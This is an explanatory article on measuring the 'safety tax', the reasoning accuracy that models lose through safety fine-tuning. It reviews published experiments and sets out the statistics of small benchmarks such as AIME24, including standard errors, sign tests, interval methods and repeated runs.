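# Measuring the Safety Tax on Small Reasoning Benchmarks

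## What the safety tax is and how it is measured

The safety tax is the reasoning ability that a language model loses when its developers train it to refuse harmful requests. The term is used for reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. This training raises their scores in mathematics, science and programming, but they also tend to comply more often with requests they should refuse. Developers therefore often add safety fine-tuning, a further stage of training that usually pairs harmful requests with refusals. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named the tax in *Safety Tax* after they found that this stage lowered the test scores of three reasoning models. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) had already written about a broader "alignment tax" in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, and found little or none in large models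 that they steered with a prompt.

Developers of reasoning models have a reason to skimp on safety training if the tax is large, and to prefer one training method over another if the tax varies between them. Published estimates often rest on a few short tests, one with only thirty problems, and on an automatic judge of what counts as harmful, so the results depend a good deal on how the researchers measured the tax.

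### Where the need for safety fine-tuning comes from

Making a reasoning model can take little data and computing time. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 difficult questions and had a Google model write a chain of thought and an answer for each. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary open model with 32 billion parameters, to imitate these responses. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs and raised the model's accuracy on a set of competition problems from 26.7% to 50.0%. Huang and colleagues did most of their work on s1.1-32B, a successor from the same project.

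Training of this kind can weaken the refusals that the model learned earlier. By Huang and colleagues' measure, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave harmful responses to 16.7% of harmful requests and s1.1-32B to 60.4%. Some of the change may come from thinking at length rather than from altered weights. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3, each with thinking mode on and off. Turning thinking on raised the share of unsafe answers at every size, by between 1.7 and 9.1 percentage points, although the difference at the largest size was not statistically significant.

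### The two-axis experiment

Nearly every study of the safety tax follows the same steps. Researchers take a reasoning model, here called the base model, and measure its accuracy on reasoning tests and the share of harmful requests to which it gives a harmful response. They then fine-tune it for safety and measure both again. If the fine-tuning works, the harmful-response rate falls. The safety tax is accuracy before fine-tuning minus accuracy after, on the same test under the same settings, so a model that goes from 60% to 55% has a tax of five percentage points. A model whose accuracy rises has a negative tax.

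The "before" and "after" scores need to be measured under the same settings because the same model can score very differently in different papers. Muennighoff and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both tested the ordinary Qwen model on the same three tests, with the same family of testing software. Muennighoff and colleagues reported 26.7%, 49.0% and 84.0%, while Huang and colleagues reported 16.67%, 40.40% and 65.20%. The scores differ by about 12 points on average, though neither set involved safety training. Anyone who took the "before" score from one paper and the "after" score from the other could therefore find a substantial tax in a model that had no safety training.

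Those three tests recur throughout the literature:

- AIME24 is the 2024 edition of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. It has thirty problems, in two sessions of fifteen, and every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, which makes marking simple. One problem is worth 3.33 percentage points.
- GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists with doctorates. According to *SOD* (2026), a paper on training small language models, the Diamond set keeps only questions that two expert checkers both answered correctly and that skilled non-experts got wrong even with the internet at hand. One question is worth about half a point.
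- MATH500 has 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty, and one problem is worth 0.2 points.

A run is one pass over a test with one sampled answer per problem. Language models pick each next token (a word or part of a word) with some randomness, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero, called greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely token. Above zero, two runs of the same model on the same problems will usually give different scores. Some researchers therefore average accuracy over k runs and report the result as avg@k, an estimate of the chance that a single attempt is right. Researchers also commonly call this quantity pass@1, but some, including Muennighoff and colleagues, use pass@1 for the score from a single greedy run.

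Harm is harder to score than arithmetic, so researchers use a safety judge, which may be a trained classifier, a general language model with instructions, or a rule that looks for phrases typical of refusals. Latif and colleagues define the resulting rate as an expected value over harmful requests and sampled responses, and note that it depends on the judge, the requests, the thinking mode and the decoding settings. It also depends on which part of the response the judge evaluates. A reasoning model may work out the details of a harmful plan in its chain of thought and then decline in its final answer, so Latif and colleagues define separate measures for the final answer alone, for harm in either part, and for the whole response evaluated at once. They also report how often the model reached a final answer, because a response that breaks off before the answer is not a refusal. The reliability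 of the judges is a large and separate question.

A model could also get a perfect score on harm tests by refusing every request. Careful studies therefore add a check for over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### The experiment that named the tax

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of s1.1-32B on 1,000 safety examples for five epochs, or passes over the data. They did this twice from the same base model, using different examples each time.

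They built the first dataset, DirectRefusal, themselves. Each example pairs a harmful question with a refusal, and the chain of thought in between is always "I should not answer this question!" The second dataset was a sample of 1,000 harmful requests from another group's dataset, SafeChain, with long chains of thought specific to each request. In one example, a user asks for classified details of an FBI investigation, and the chain of thought covers the user's possible motives, the law and the damage a leak could do before the refusal. Training on eight GPUs took about ten minutes for DirectRefusal and about fifteen for SafeChain.

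To measure harm, the researchers gave each model 1,000 questions from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful prompts, and judged the answers with the collection's own moderation model. They measured reasoning with the three tests described above. They do not report the temperature or the number of runs. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA Diamond | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful-response rate |
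|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (ordinary model) | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| s1.1-32B (base model) | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |

Fine-tuning on DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful responses but lowered average accuracy by 30.91 points. The fine-tuned model did worse on every test than the ordinary Qwen model that s1.1-32B was built on, so it lost more accuracy than reasoning training had added. SafeChain cut the harmful-response rate by about half and lowered average accuracy by 7.09 points.

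The safety comparison between the two datasets is uneven. Huang and colleagues drew the DirectRefusal questions from a dataset related to BeaverTails, the collection they used for testing, whereas the SafeChain requests come from a different source. The test prompts were new to both models, but they were more similar to the DirectRefusal model's training data, which probably makes its rate of 0.8% look better than it should.

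An accuracy score doesn't show why a model fails. A model trained for five passes over a thousand examples with one-sentence thinking may have lost some mathematical ability, learned to think briefly about everything, or begun to refuse some harmless problems. All three would lower its MATH500 score, but they would need different remedies. Huang and colleagues did not test for over-refusal.

The average also gives AIME24 the same weight as MATH500, which has almost seventeen times as many problems. After SafeChain training, the model's correct answers fell from 12 to 9 on AIME24, from 116 to 102 on GPQA Diamond, and from 458 to 437 on MATH500. The drop on AIME24 accounts for nearly half of the 7.09-point tax, yet a difference of three problems in thirty may be due to chance. Pooling all 728 problems gives a smaller tax of 5.2 points, with accuracy falling from 80.5% to 75.3%. For DirectRefusal,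 pooling raises the tax from 30.9 points to 36.8, because that model got 214 fewer problems right on MATH500 alone.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two more models built on the same Qwen model, reporting only GPQA Diamond. DirectRefusal lowered both scores by about 15 points, but the effects of SafeChain differed. One model was a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained on outputs of its R1 reasoning model. With SafeChain, it lost one point, or two questions, and its harmful-response rate fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. The other, LIMO, lost eight points, and its harmful-response rate went from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek model lost less because a closely related model had written the SafeChain responses, so the training text resembled what it would have produced itself. They conclude that the trade-off seems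 unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, although they note that they tried only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, and that reinforcement learning might give different results. The LIMO result fits the idea of a trade-off poorly, since the model lost accuracy without becoming safer.

### The opposite finding from the SafeChain authors

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) reported in *SAFECHAIN* that their SafeChain dataset preserved reasoning, but Huang and colleagues wrote that their own results contradicted this. Jiang, Xu and colleagues had fine-tuned two smaller DeepSeek models, R1-7B and R1-8B, named for their size in billions of parameters. As a control, they trained the same models on a second dataset, WJ-40K, which has the same requests but responses by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that writes no long chain of thought. They used greedy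 decoding throughout and the classifier Llama-Guard as the safety judge. The table shows a selection of their results in percent, with their safety scores converted to harmful-response rates on StrongReject, a set of 310 requests that violate usage policies. The last column shows results on XSTest, a set of prompts that checks for over-refusal.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | Harmful responses (StrongReject) | Refusals (XSTest) |
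|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B (base model) | 81.0 | 83.4 | 40.0 | 39.3 | 63.6 | 3.2 |
| R1-7B + WJ-40K | 75.7 | 79.4 | 33.3 | 14.5 | 4.8 | 8.4 |
| R1-7B + SafeChain | 79.5 | 83.6 | 33.3 | 39.6 | 46.6 | 4.4 |
| R1-8B (base model) | 74.1 | 86.6 | 16.7 | 40.4 | 53.4 | 2.0 |
| R1-8B + WJ-40K | 69.7 | 70.0 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| R1-8B + SafeChain | 74.1 | 83.2 | 43.3 | 40.5 | 37.7 | 2.4 |

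GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test. The SafeChain models score close to their base models on most of these benchmarks, which is the basis for the claim that their reasoning survived. Training on the control data improved safety far more but also damaged reasoning far more, much as DirectRefusal did in the study by Huang and colleagues. In both studies, training on responses without a long chain of thought improved safety the most and harmed reasoning the most.

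After SafeChain training, R1-7B solved two fewer of the thirty AIME24 problems, while R1-8B solved eight more, going from 5 to 13. Training to decline harmful requests is unlikely to have more than doubled R1-8B's skill at competition mathematics, particularly as its MATH500 score fell by 3.4 points. Still, AIME24 has a large effect on the average. R1-8B improved by 7.7 points across the three mathematics tests, but got worse by 1.7 points when AIME24 is excluded. Two further programming tests showed similarly odd results. On HumanEval, R1-7B rose from 39.0% to 63.4% with SafeChain and to 62.2% with the control data, which suggests something like a change in how the model formats its code more than new ability.

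The two papers contradict each other less than Huang and colleagues suggest, because their experiments differed. Jiang and colleagues trained on all 40,000 SafeChain examples, of which 22,112 are harmless requests with helpful answers, some worded to look like attacks. Huang and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples, all harmful, and went over them five times. Training only on refusals does less to preserve a model's other behavior. Jiang and colleagues also used only DeepSeek's R1 models. The one R1 model that Huang and colleagues trained on SafeChain data answered only two fewer GPQA Diamond questions correctly afterward, which agrees with Jiang and colleagues' results.

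### A formal definition, and a bias in it

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, put the tax into symbols. Let J be a model's expected score on some distribution of harmless reasoning problems, averaged over both the problems and the model's random responses. With J₀ for the base model and J₁ for the same model after safety fine-tuning, their definition is

tax = max(J₀ − J₁, 0).

If accuracy falls, the tax equals the fall. If accuracy stays the same or rises, the tax is zero.

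The definition ties the tax to a particular distribution of problems, so one model can have several taxes at once. With Sun and colleagues' own training method, the AIME24 scores of their three smaller models rose from 30.00% to 33.33%, stayed at 56.67%, and rose from 66.67% to 70.00%. Each rise is one more problem solved, and by the definition the tax is zero for all three models. On LiveCodeBench, the second model fell from 39.76% to 33.73%, a tax of six points.

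The cut-off at zero is a problem because researchers apply it to test results, which contain chance error, and cutting off noisy figures at zero raises their average. It would be harmless for true expected scores, where it would only change what a gain is called, but nobody observes those.

Suppose the true tax is zero and the measured drop has a standard error of s, so chance typically moves it by about s in either direction. If the errors are normally distributed, half of all experiments will show a gain, which the definition counts as zero tax. The other half will show a drop, with an average size of s × √(2/π), or about 0.8s. The expected measured tax across all experiments is therefore about 0.4s. With a standard error of ten points, or three problems on AIME24, a training method that does not harm reasoning would have an expected measured tax of four points.

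For a true drop of t, the expected value of the reported tax is

t × Φ(t/s) + s × φ(t/s),

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal curve. When t is twice s or more, the second term and the shortfall in the first nearly cancel, and the bias all but disappears. It does the most harm for small taxes, which are the ones that developers of gentler training methods hope to demonstrate. Even a method that truly improves accuracy by s will show an average tax of 0.08s.

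Testing more models does not remove the bias. If the models have no true tax, the average plain difference approaches zero as models are added, while the average cut-off difference approaches 0.4s. Keeping the sign is therefore safer, and "safety tax" from here on means the plain difference, which can be negative. Sun and colleagues' analysis supports this choice by showing that a small safety training step harms reasoning only when it moves the model's weights against the direction that would improve reasoning, and helps when the two directions agree.

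The AIME24 scores of the two SafeChain models show how much the sign of the difference can matter. R1-7B lost 6.7 points and R1-8B gained 26.7, an average gain of 10 points. With the cut-off, R1-8B's gain counts as zero, and the same four scores yield an average tax of 3.3 points.

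## What a single run on thirty problems can show

On a test as short as AIME24, luck can easily change one or two answers in a run. Each answer is worth 3.3 points, so this is enough to reorder models with similar scores, as Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues point out in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025).

Huang and colleagues' published scores for s1.1-32B probably come from single runs. All twelve accuracy figures in their main results correspond to a whole number of correct answers, such as 12 of 30 or 116 of 198, whereas averages over several runs usually would not.

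### The error of one score and of a difference

Suppose a model has probability p of solving a problem drawn at random from all the problems of a given kind. It scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the variance of that score is p(1 − p). Over n independent problems the variances add up, so the standard error of the model's accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

At 40% accuracy on thirty problems, this is √(0.24/30), or 8.9 points. On 500 problems it would be 2.2 points.

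This error has two parts, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measures separately for many models and tests. Run-to-run spread arises because a model may answer the same problem differently each time. Question-sampling error arises because the examiners could have set thirty other problems of the same kind, which might have been easier or harder for the model. The formula covers both. Question-sampling error matters here because AIME24 is used as evidence of general mathematical ability. A researcher could ignore it if they cared only about these thirty problems. Greedy decoding removes most of the run-to-run spread but none of the question-sampling error.

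A safety tax combines the errors of two scores. If the errors are independent, their variances add:

error of the difference = √(error before² + error after²).

When a score on AIME24 falls from 40% to 30%, the standard error of the difference is 12.2 points. For two models that both score 40%, it is 12.6. The ten-point drop of s1.1-32B after SafeChain training is therefore less than one standard error. An approximate 95% interval for the true change runs from a loss of 34 points to a gain of 14.

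### Counting problems lost and gained

Assuming the two scores are independent wastes information, because both models answered the same problems. If problem 15 is very hard for both, it lowers both scores and cancels out of the difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore recommends comparing models problem by problem. This reduces the variance of the difference by 2Cov/n, where Cov is the covariance across problems between the two models' chances of success.

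Across more than a hundred thousand pairs of models, Wang found that the paired error of a difference is usually about as large as the error of a single score. For two models near 40% on AIME24, the paired error is about 9 points instead of 12.6. This also implies that the two models will disagree on about seven of the thirty problems even if they are equally good.

Only the problems that one model solved and the other failed are evidence about which model is better. A problem is "lost" if the base model solved it and the safety-trained model did not, and "gained" if the reverse happened. If safety training has no effect on accuracy, whether each of these problems is lost or gained is like a fair coin toss. The exact sign test, also known as the exact McNemar test, gives the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. With three losses and no gains,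 the probability that all three would be losses is 1/8. Doubling this to include the equally uneven case of three gains gives a p-value of 0.25.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use this test to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. They look only for losses, so they use a one-sided version, which does not double the probability. This version suits a researcher who decided in advance to look only for a tax. But safety training sometimes raises scores, and papers report those gains too, so the two-sided version is the fairer default. The table shows how many problems a model must lose on a thirty-problem test before the p-value falls below 0.05.

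| Problems gained | Losses needed, two-sided | Net drop (points) | Losses needed, one-sided | Net drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 20.0 | 5 | 16.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 23.3 | 7 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 26.7 | 9 | 23.3 |
| 3 | 12 | 30.0 | 10 | 23.3 |
| 4 | 13 | 30.0 | 12 | 26.7 |

In a single run on thirty problems, a net drop must be at least six problems, or 20 percentage points, to reach the 5% level in the two-sided test. That minimum applies when the safety-trained model solves no problems that the base model missed. If it solves a few, the drop must be larger. The base model s1.1-32B solved twelve problems, so its safety-trained version could lose at most twelve. If that version also solved four new ones, even losing all twelve would not be significant at the 5% level.

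This threshold also distorts the results that pass it. If the true tax is ten points and the models disagree about as often as Wang's rule implies, roughly one experiment in ten will give a significant drop, and each of those will show a tax of at least 20 points. A reader who trusts only significant results from single AIME runs will therefore see either no tax or one at least twice its true size.

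Larger tests can detect far smaller losses. Kübler and colleagues ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,282 questions, with and without a memory-saving change to its arithmetic. Accuracy fell by 0.29 points, and a one-sided test on the pooled questions gave a p-value of 0.025.

Tests of about AIME's size are often inconclusive. In an example from outside mathematics, *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) compared a Google model with an OpenAI model on German questions and found a gap of 14.3 points, with a p-value of 0.39. Those figures are consistent with a 28-question test in which one model correctly answered eight questions that the other missed, and missed four that the other got right.

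### The safety tax of s1.1-32B, test by test

The model solved three fewer AIME24 problems after SafeChain training. If it lost three problems it had previously solved and gained no new ones, the p-value would be 0.25, the lowest possible for this difference. Five losses and two gains would be more typical of two models at this level, and would give a p-value of 0.45.

DirectRefusal training lowered the AIME24 score from 12 to 4. If the model lost eight problems it had previously solved and gained none, the p-value is 0.008. Ten losses and two gains give 0.039, while eleven losses and three gains give 0.057, just above the 0.05 threshold. Huang and colleagues published only totals, so readers cannot tell which case applies. Fisher's exact test, which needs only the totals and treats the two runs as unrelated, gives 0.039. This is fair evidence of a loss, and the drops of 46 and 214 correct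 answers on the other two tests confirm it.

SafeChain is the harder case. The table uses the formula for independent errors.

| Test | Correct before | Correct after | Drop (points) | Standard error (points) | Drop ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (30) | 12 | 9 | 10.0 | 12.2 | 0.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (198) | 116 | 102 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| MATH500 (500) | 458 | 437 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

A ratio of about 2 corresponds to the 5% level, so only the MATH500 drop is significant, although it is the smallest of the three. It would almost certainly pass the paired test as well. The base model failed 42 MATH500 problems. Even if the safety-trained model had solved 35 of them, which is very unlikely, it would have had to fail 56 that the base model solved to finish with 21 fewer correct answers, and the p-value would still be about 0.04.

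The GPQA Diamond drop is borderline. It would be statistically significant on the paired test if the safety-trained model gained no more than about fifteen questions. Wang's rule suggests about eighteen gains, which would give a p-value between 0.06 and 0.07. Huang and colleagues could resolve this by publishing which questions each model answered correctly.

The same arithmetic weakens one of their explanations. They suggested that their DeepSeek model lost less accuracy on GPQA Diamond than LIMO did because a related model had written the SafeChain responses. Each model's drop has a standard error of about 5 points, so the difference between the two drops has a standard error of about 7. The observed difference is also 7 points. The explanation may be right, but these results give little reason to think that the drops really differ.

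A significant result does not show what caused the change. R1-8B's rise from 5 to 13 correct AIME24 answers would pass the sign test if the model failed no more than two problems it had previously solved. But Jiang and colleagues made more than twenty before-and-after comparisons, and about one in twenty will pass by chance if nothing has changed. The test also treats switches between right and wrong as independent, but a single change, such as a new way of formatting answers, can affect many problems at once.

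### Averaging tests of unequal size

The average SafeChain loss of 7.09 points that Huang and colleagues report has a standard error of one third of the square root of the three summed variances:

√(12.2² + 5.0² + 1.9²)/3 ≈ 4.5 points.

AIME24 supplies only 4% of the problems but contributes 84% of the average's variance. The average is 7.1 ± 4.5 points, or 1.6 standard errors from zero, which is weaker evidence of a tax than MATH500 provides alone. Wang warns that, in a more extreme case, averaging a test of about 10,000 questions with one of about 100 will probably give a worse comparison than using the larger test alone.

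The usual remedy is to weight each drop by one divided by its variance. MATH500 then gets 85% of the weight, GPQA Diamond 13% and AIME24 2%. The table compares this with two other ways of combining the tests.

| Weighting | Drop (points) | Standard error (points) | Drop ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each test equally | 7.1 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Each problem equally | 5.2 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| By precision | 4.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

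Wang prefers to divide each drop by its own error and then combine the ratios. Adding the three SafeChain ratios and dividing by √3 gives 2.5. So the three methods that allow for the size of the tests all give fairly good evidence that this model lost some accuracy from SafeChain training, and the published average obscures this.

These figures treat each score as a single run and the "before" and "after" errors as independent. Assuming independence probably makes the errors too large, since the models answered the same problems. A precision-weighted average also estimates the size of the tax only if the true drop is about the same on every test. Otherwise it mostly measures the drop on MATH500. The errors also cover only the testing of one finished model. Fine-tuning s1.1-32B again on the same data in a different order could produce a different tax.

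The formula also assumes that the problems are independent. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, shows how much this can matter on a test that generates many variants of school-level word problems from templates. The standard deviation of a score on 100 problems was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Problems from a single competition are not variants of one another, so the effect should be much smaller for AIME24. For MATH500, Qiu found that ordinary intervals were wide enough as long as the mix of subjects and difficulty levels stayed fixed.

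With problem-by-problem results, researchers could also choose a method to suit the damage they expect. Kübler and colleagues found in simulations that pooling all losses and gains into one sign test works best when a model has become worse at everything. If the damage affects only one benchmark, it is better to use the benchmark with the most significant drop and correct for having selected it. Safety training could cause either kind of damage, so researchers should choose the method before seeing the results.

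### Intervals for small tests

The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is nearly normally distributed. Miller recommended this method for language model tests in general, provided they have many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) replied in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many important tests are too small for it.

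The method fails most visibly for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model solves none of the thirty problems, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width, as if the model were certain to fail every such problem. If it solves 27, 28 or 29, the interval extends past 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults when they drew intervals for models on the fifteen problems of one 2025 AIME session.

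The intervals also contain the true value too rarely, which is harder to notice. Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of tests with known true accuracies and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller tests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that on thirty-question tests, the t-interval, a close relative of the normal interval, contained the true value 83.5% of the time in simulations and 91.8% of the time on data from real evaluations. The bootstrap, which estimates error by resampling the test's own questions, did slightly worse in both. The Wilson interval contained the true value about 96% of the time in both.

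The normal method computes the standard error from the observed score. For each possible true accuracy p, Wilson's method computes the standard error that p would imply, and includes p in the interval if the observed score is within 1.96 standard errors of p. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation, which makes it somewhat wider than necessary. A Bayesian interval that initially treats all accuracies as equally likely is close to Wilson's. The table gives 95% intervals, in percent, for four scores on a thirty-problem test.

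| Correct answers | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 11.4 | 0 to 11.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 to 25.5 | 5.3 to 29.7 | 3.8 to 30.7 |
| 12 | 22.5 to 57.5 | 24.6 to 57.7 | 22.7 to 59.4 |
| 28 | 84.4 to 102.3 | 78.7 to 98.2 | 77.9 to 99.2 |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval for a single score. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) largely agrees, and finds the normal interval least reliable when a test is small and accuracy is high. It recommends the Agresti–Coull interval, a slightly more conservative version of Wilson's. Nobody in this debate objects to the normal interval for tests with thousands of questions. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a size at which it becomes safe, while Wang accepts it above about 100 questions. By either view, it is a poor choice for AIME24.

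For the base model's 12 correct answers, though, all the methods give nearly the same interval, about 35 points wide, and no formula can narrow it much without more data. The choice of method matters most for very weak and very strong models.

Bayesian methods can also compare two models. If we assume that all accuracies are equally likely beforehand and that the two models' results are independent, the AIME24 scores give a probability of about 79% that SafeChain training lowered accuracy, and about 99% for DirectRefusal. The 79% figure is probably easier to interpret than a p-value of 0.25 or more, and it leads to the same judgment that a loss is more likely than not but far from established.

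*Don't Pass@k* (2025), which tests a Bayesian method on AIME problems, treats a gap between two models as meaningful when their intervals do not overlap. This rule is stricter than a test of the difference itself. If the base model solves 12 of 30 problems and the safety-trained model solves 4, their intervals overlap between about 25% and 30%, so a loss of two thirds of the correct answers would not count as meaningful. An interval for the difference is a better way to test whether a tax exists.

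### How a high score can hide a tax

A larger test has a smaller error, but it can still miss a tax if the problems are too easy. A model that solves a problem almost every time will probably still solve it after mild damage. Kübler and colleagues ran a small Llama model ten times on a test of 12,032 questions and found that it got 5,604 of them either right every time or wrong every time. They argue that such questions add cost to a comparison without adding evidence. Such questions also dilute the result: if a model always solves 400 of 500 problems, a loss of 20 points on the other 100 lowers the overall score by only 4 points.

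Odds give a rough idea of how much a safety tax shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. The odds of a correct answer are p/(1 − p), and a fall from 40% to 30% multiplies them by 0.64. Suppose safety training multiplied the overall odds on any test by the same factor. The table shows what would happen on a test of 500 problems.

| Score before | Score after | Drop (points) | Standard error (points) | Drop ÷ error |
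|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40.0% | 30.0% | 10.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 70.0% | 60.0% | 10.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 91.6% | 87.5% | 4.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 98.0% | 96.9% | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

As a model's starting score approaches 100%, the sampling error shrinks, but the drop caused by safety training shrinks faster. For a model that starts at 98%, the same damage lowers the score by about one point, which is easy to mistake for noise. A developer could then report that safety training did not harm reasoning, when a harder test of the same size would have shown a clear loss.

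The third row is close to what happened to s1.1-32B. After SafeChain training, its MATH500 score fell from 91.6% to 87.4%, which multiplied its odds of a correct answer by 0.64, the same factor as on AIME24. On GPQA Diamond the factor was 0.75. The damage may have been similar on all three benchmarks, with scores falling by 10.0 points on AIME24, 7.1 on GPQA Diamond and 4.2 on MATH500 partly because they started at different levels. The AIME24 figure is too uncertain to confirm this.

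The precision-weighted average gives most weight to the tests on which a tax looks smallest, because scores near the ceiling have small standard errors. It is a good way to find out whether the model lost accuracy, but its estimate of 4.7 points probably understates the loss on harder problems.

A test can also be too hard to reveal a loss. R1-8B solved only five AIME24 problems before safety training, so even a fall to zero would not have been significant at the 5% level in the two-sided test. When Jiang and colleagues trained it on responses without long chains of thought, it still solved five AIME24 problems, but its MATH500 score fell from 86.6% to 70.0%.

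## How many runs are needed to detect a drop

AIME24 has only thirty problems, but researchers can run a model on it many times. Extra runs reduce the error from randomness in the model's answers, but not the error from having so few problems. How much they help depends on the sizes of these two errors and on whether the researcher wants to measure one model's score or the difference between two models' scores.

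### The two parts of the error

Suppose a model solves problem i in a share pᵢ of its attempts. A single attempt has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and averaging k attempts divides this by k. The pᵢ also differ between problems, so thirty other problems would have given a different average. The variance of avg@k on n problems is therefore

[Var(pᵢ) + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/k]/n.

The Var(pᵢ) term accounts for question-sampling error, and the other term for the run-to-run spread. With one run, the formula reduces to p(1 − p)/n, the binomial formula for a single score.

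Two models with the same average score can differ greatly in how much of their error comes from randomness between runs. If a model always solves the same fifteen of the thirty problems and never solves the rest, every run gives 50%, so repeating the test doesn't reduce the error. If it solves each problem half the time, its scores have a standard deviation of 9.1 points, and averaging repeated runs can remove nearly all of the error. Real models fall in between. In Miller's example, where the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two runs cut the variance by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

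*New Report*, published in 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" (performance on the questions in the test) from "generalized accuracy" (performance on all questions of that kind). Most people who speak of a safety tax mean a loss of generalized accuracy. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

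### How far scores move between runs

To measure the run-to-run spread, Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine open reasoning models twenty times each on AIME24, MATH500 and AMC23 (a forty-problem competition), changing only the random seed. Six of the models had 1.5 billion parameters and three had 7 billion. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest variation on the two small tests, AIME24 and AMC23.

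The upper end of that range is too high for a standard deviation on AIME24. If a model's answers to different problems are independent, the standard deviation on thirty problems cannot exceed 9.1 points. Fifteen points is closer to the expected gap between the best and worst of twenty runs when the standard deviation is 4. A later table in the same paper covers a larger set of models over ten runs, and none has an AIME24 standard deviation above 8.9 points. Among the sixteen models that average more than 25%, the median is about 5. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) ran each test eight times and found standard deviations below 5 points on AIME and below 2 on GPQA. A standard deviation of 5 points is therefore a reasonable assumption for AIME24, although individual models range from about 3 to 9.

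Hochlehnert and colleagues also resampled their runs to see how the average steadies as more runs are added. It was very unstable with one run, still unstable with two, and much steadier by ten. They recommend at least ten runs for small tests.

Their figures for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, the smallest of DeepSeek's R1 models, show what ten runs can and cannot do. It averaged 28.7% on AIME24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. By the binomial formula, a single run at that accuracy has a total standard error of

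√(0.287 × 0.713/30) = 8.3 points.

Variation between runs accounts for 4.8² = 23 of the total variance of 8.26² = 68, or about a third. The remaining 45 comes from question sampling, which has a standard error of √45 = 6.7 points. Ten runs reduce the total standard error from 8.3 points to 6.9, and unlimited runs would reduce it only to 6.7. Averaging ten runs therefore gives a quite precise estimate of how well the model does on these thirty problems, but barely improves the estimate of how well it would do on thirty others.

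The one-third figure is rough. A standard deviation from ten runs has a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, so the true spread could plausibly be anywhere from 3.3 points to 8.3, the maximum for this accuracy. Wang recommends a much better estimate based on the results for each problem. If a model solves a problem in a share p̂ of k attempts, its run variance on that problem is about p̂(1 − p̂) × k/(k − 1). Averaging this over the problems, dividing by the number of problems n and taking the square root gives the spread. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the variance of the cruder estimate was about 500 times that of the per-problem estimate.

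The 300 answers from ten runs on thirty problems are not equivalent to answers to 300 independent problems. Treating them that way gives a standard error of 2.6 points for the DeepSeek model. The correct figure is 1.5 points for accuracy on these thirty problems and 6.9 points for accuracy on problems of this kind. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found the same problem with real data when they ran 16 models five times on 99 recent programming problems. Intervals that pooled all the answers were about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the problems in the test.

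Zhou and colleagues also calculated that unlimited runs could narrow the interval for a model's score on new problems by 14% for the median model and 23% at most. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for 80% of problems, which left little randomness to average out. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, lower than is usual for reasoning models, so their run-to-run spread was probably smaller. But for the DeepSeek model on AIME24, which ran at a higher temperature, unlimited runs could narrow the interval by 19%, which is within their range.

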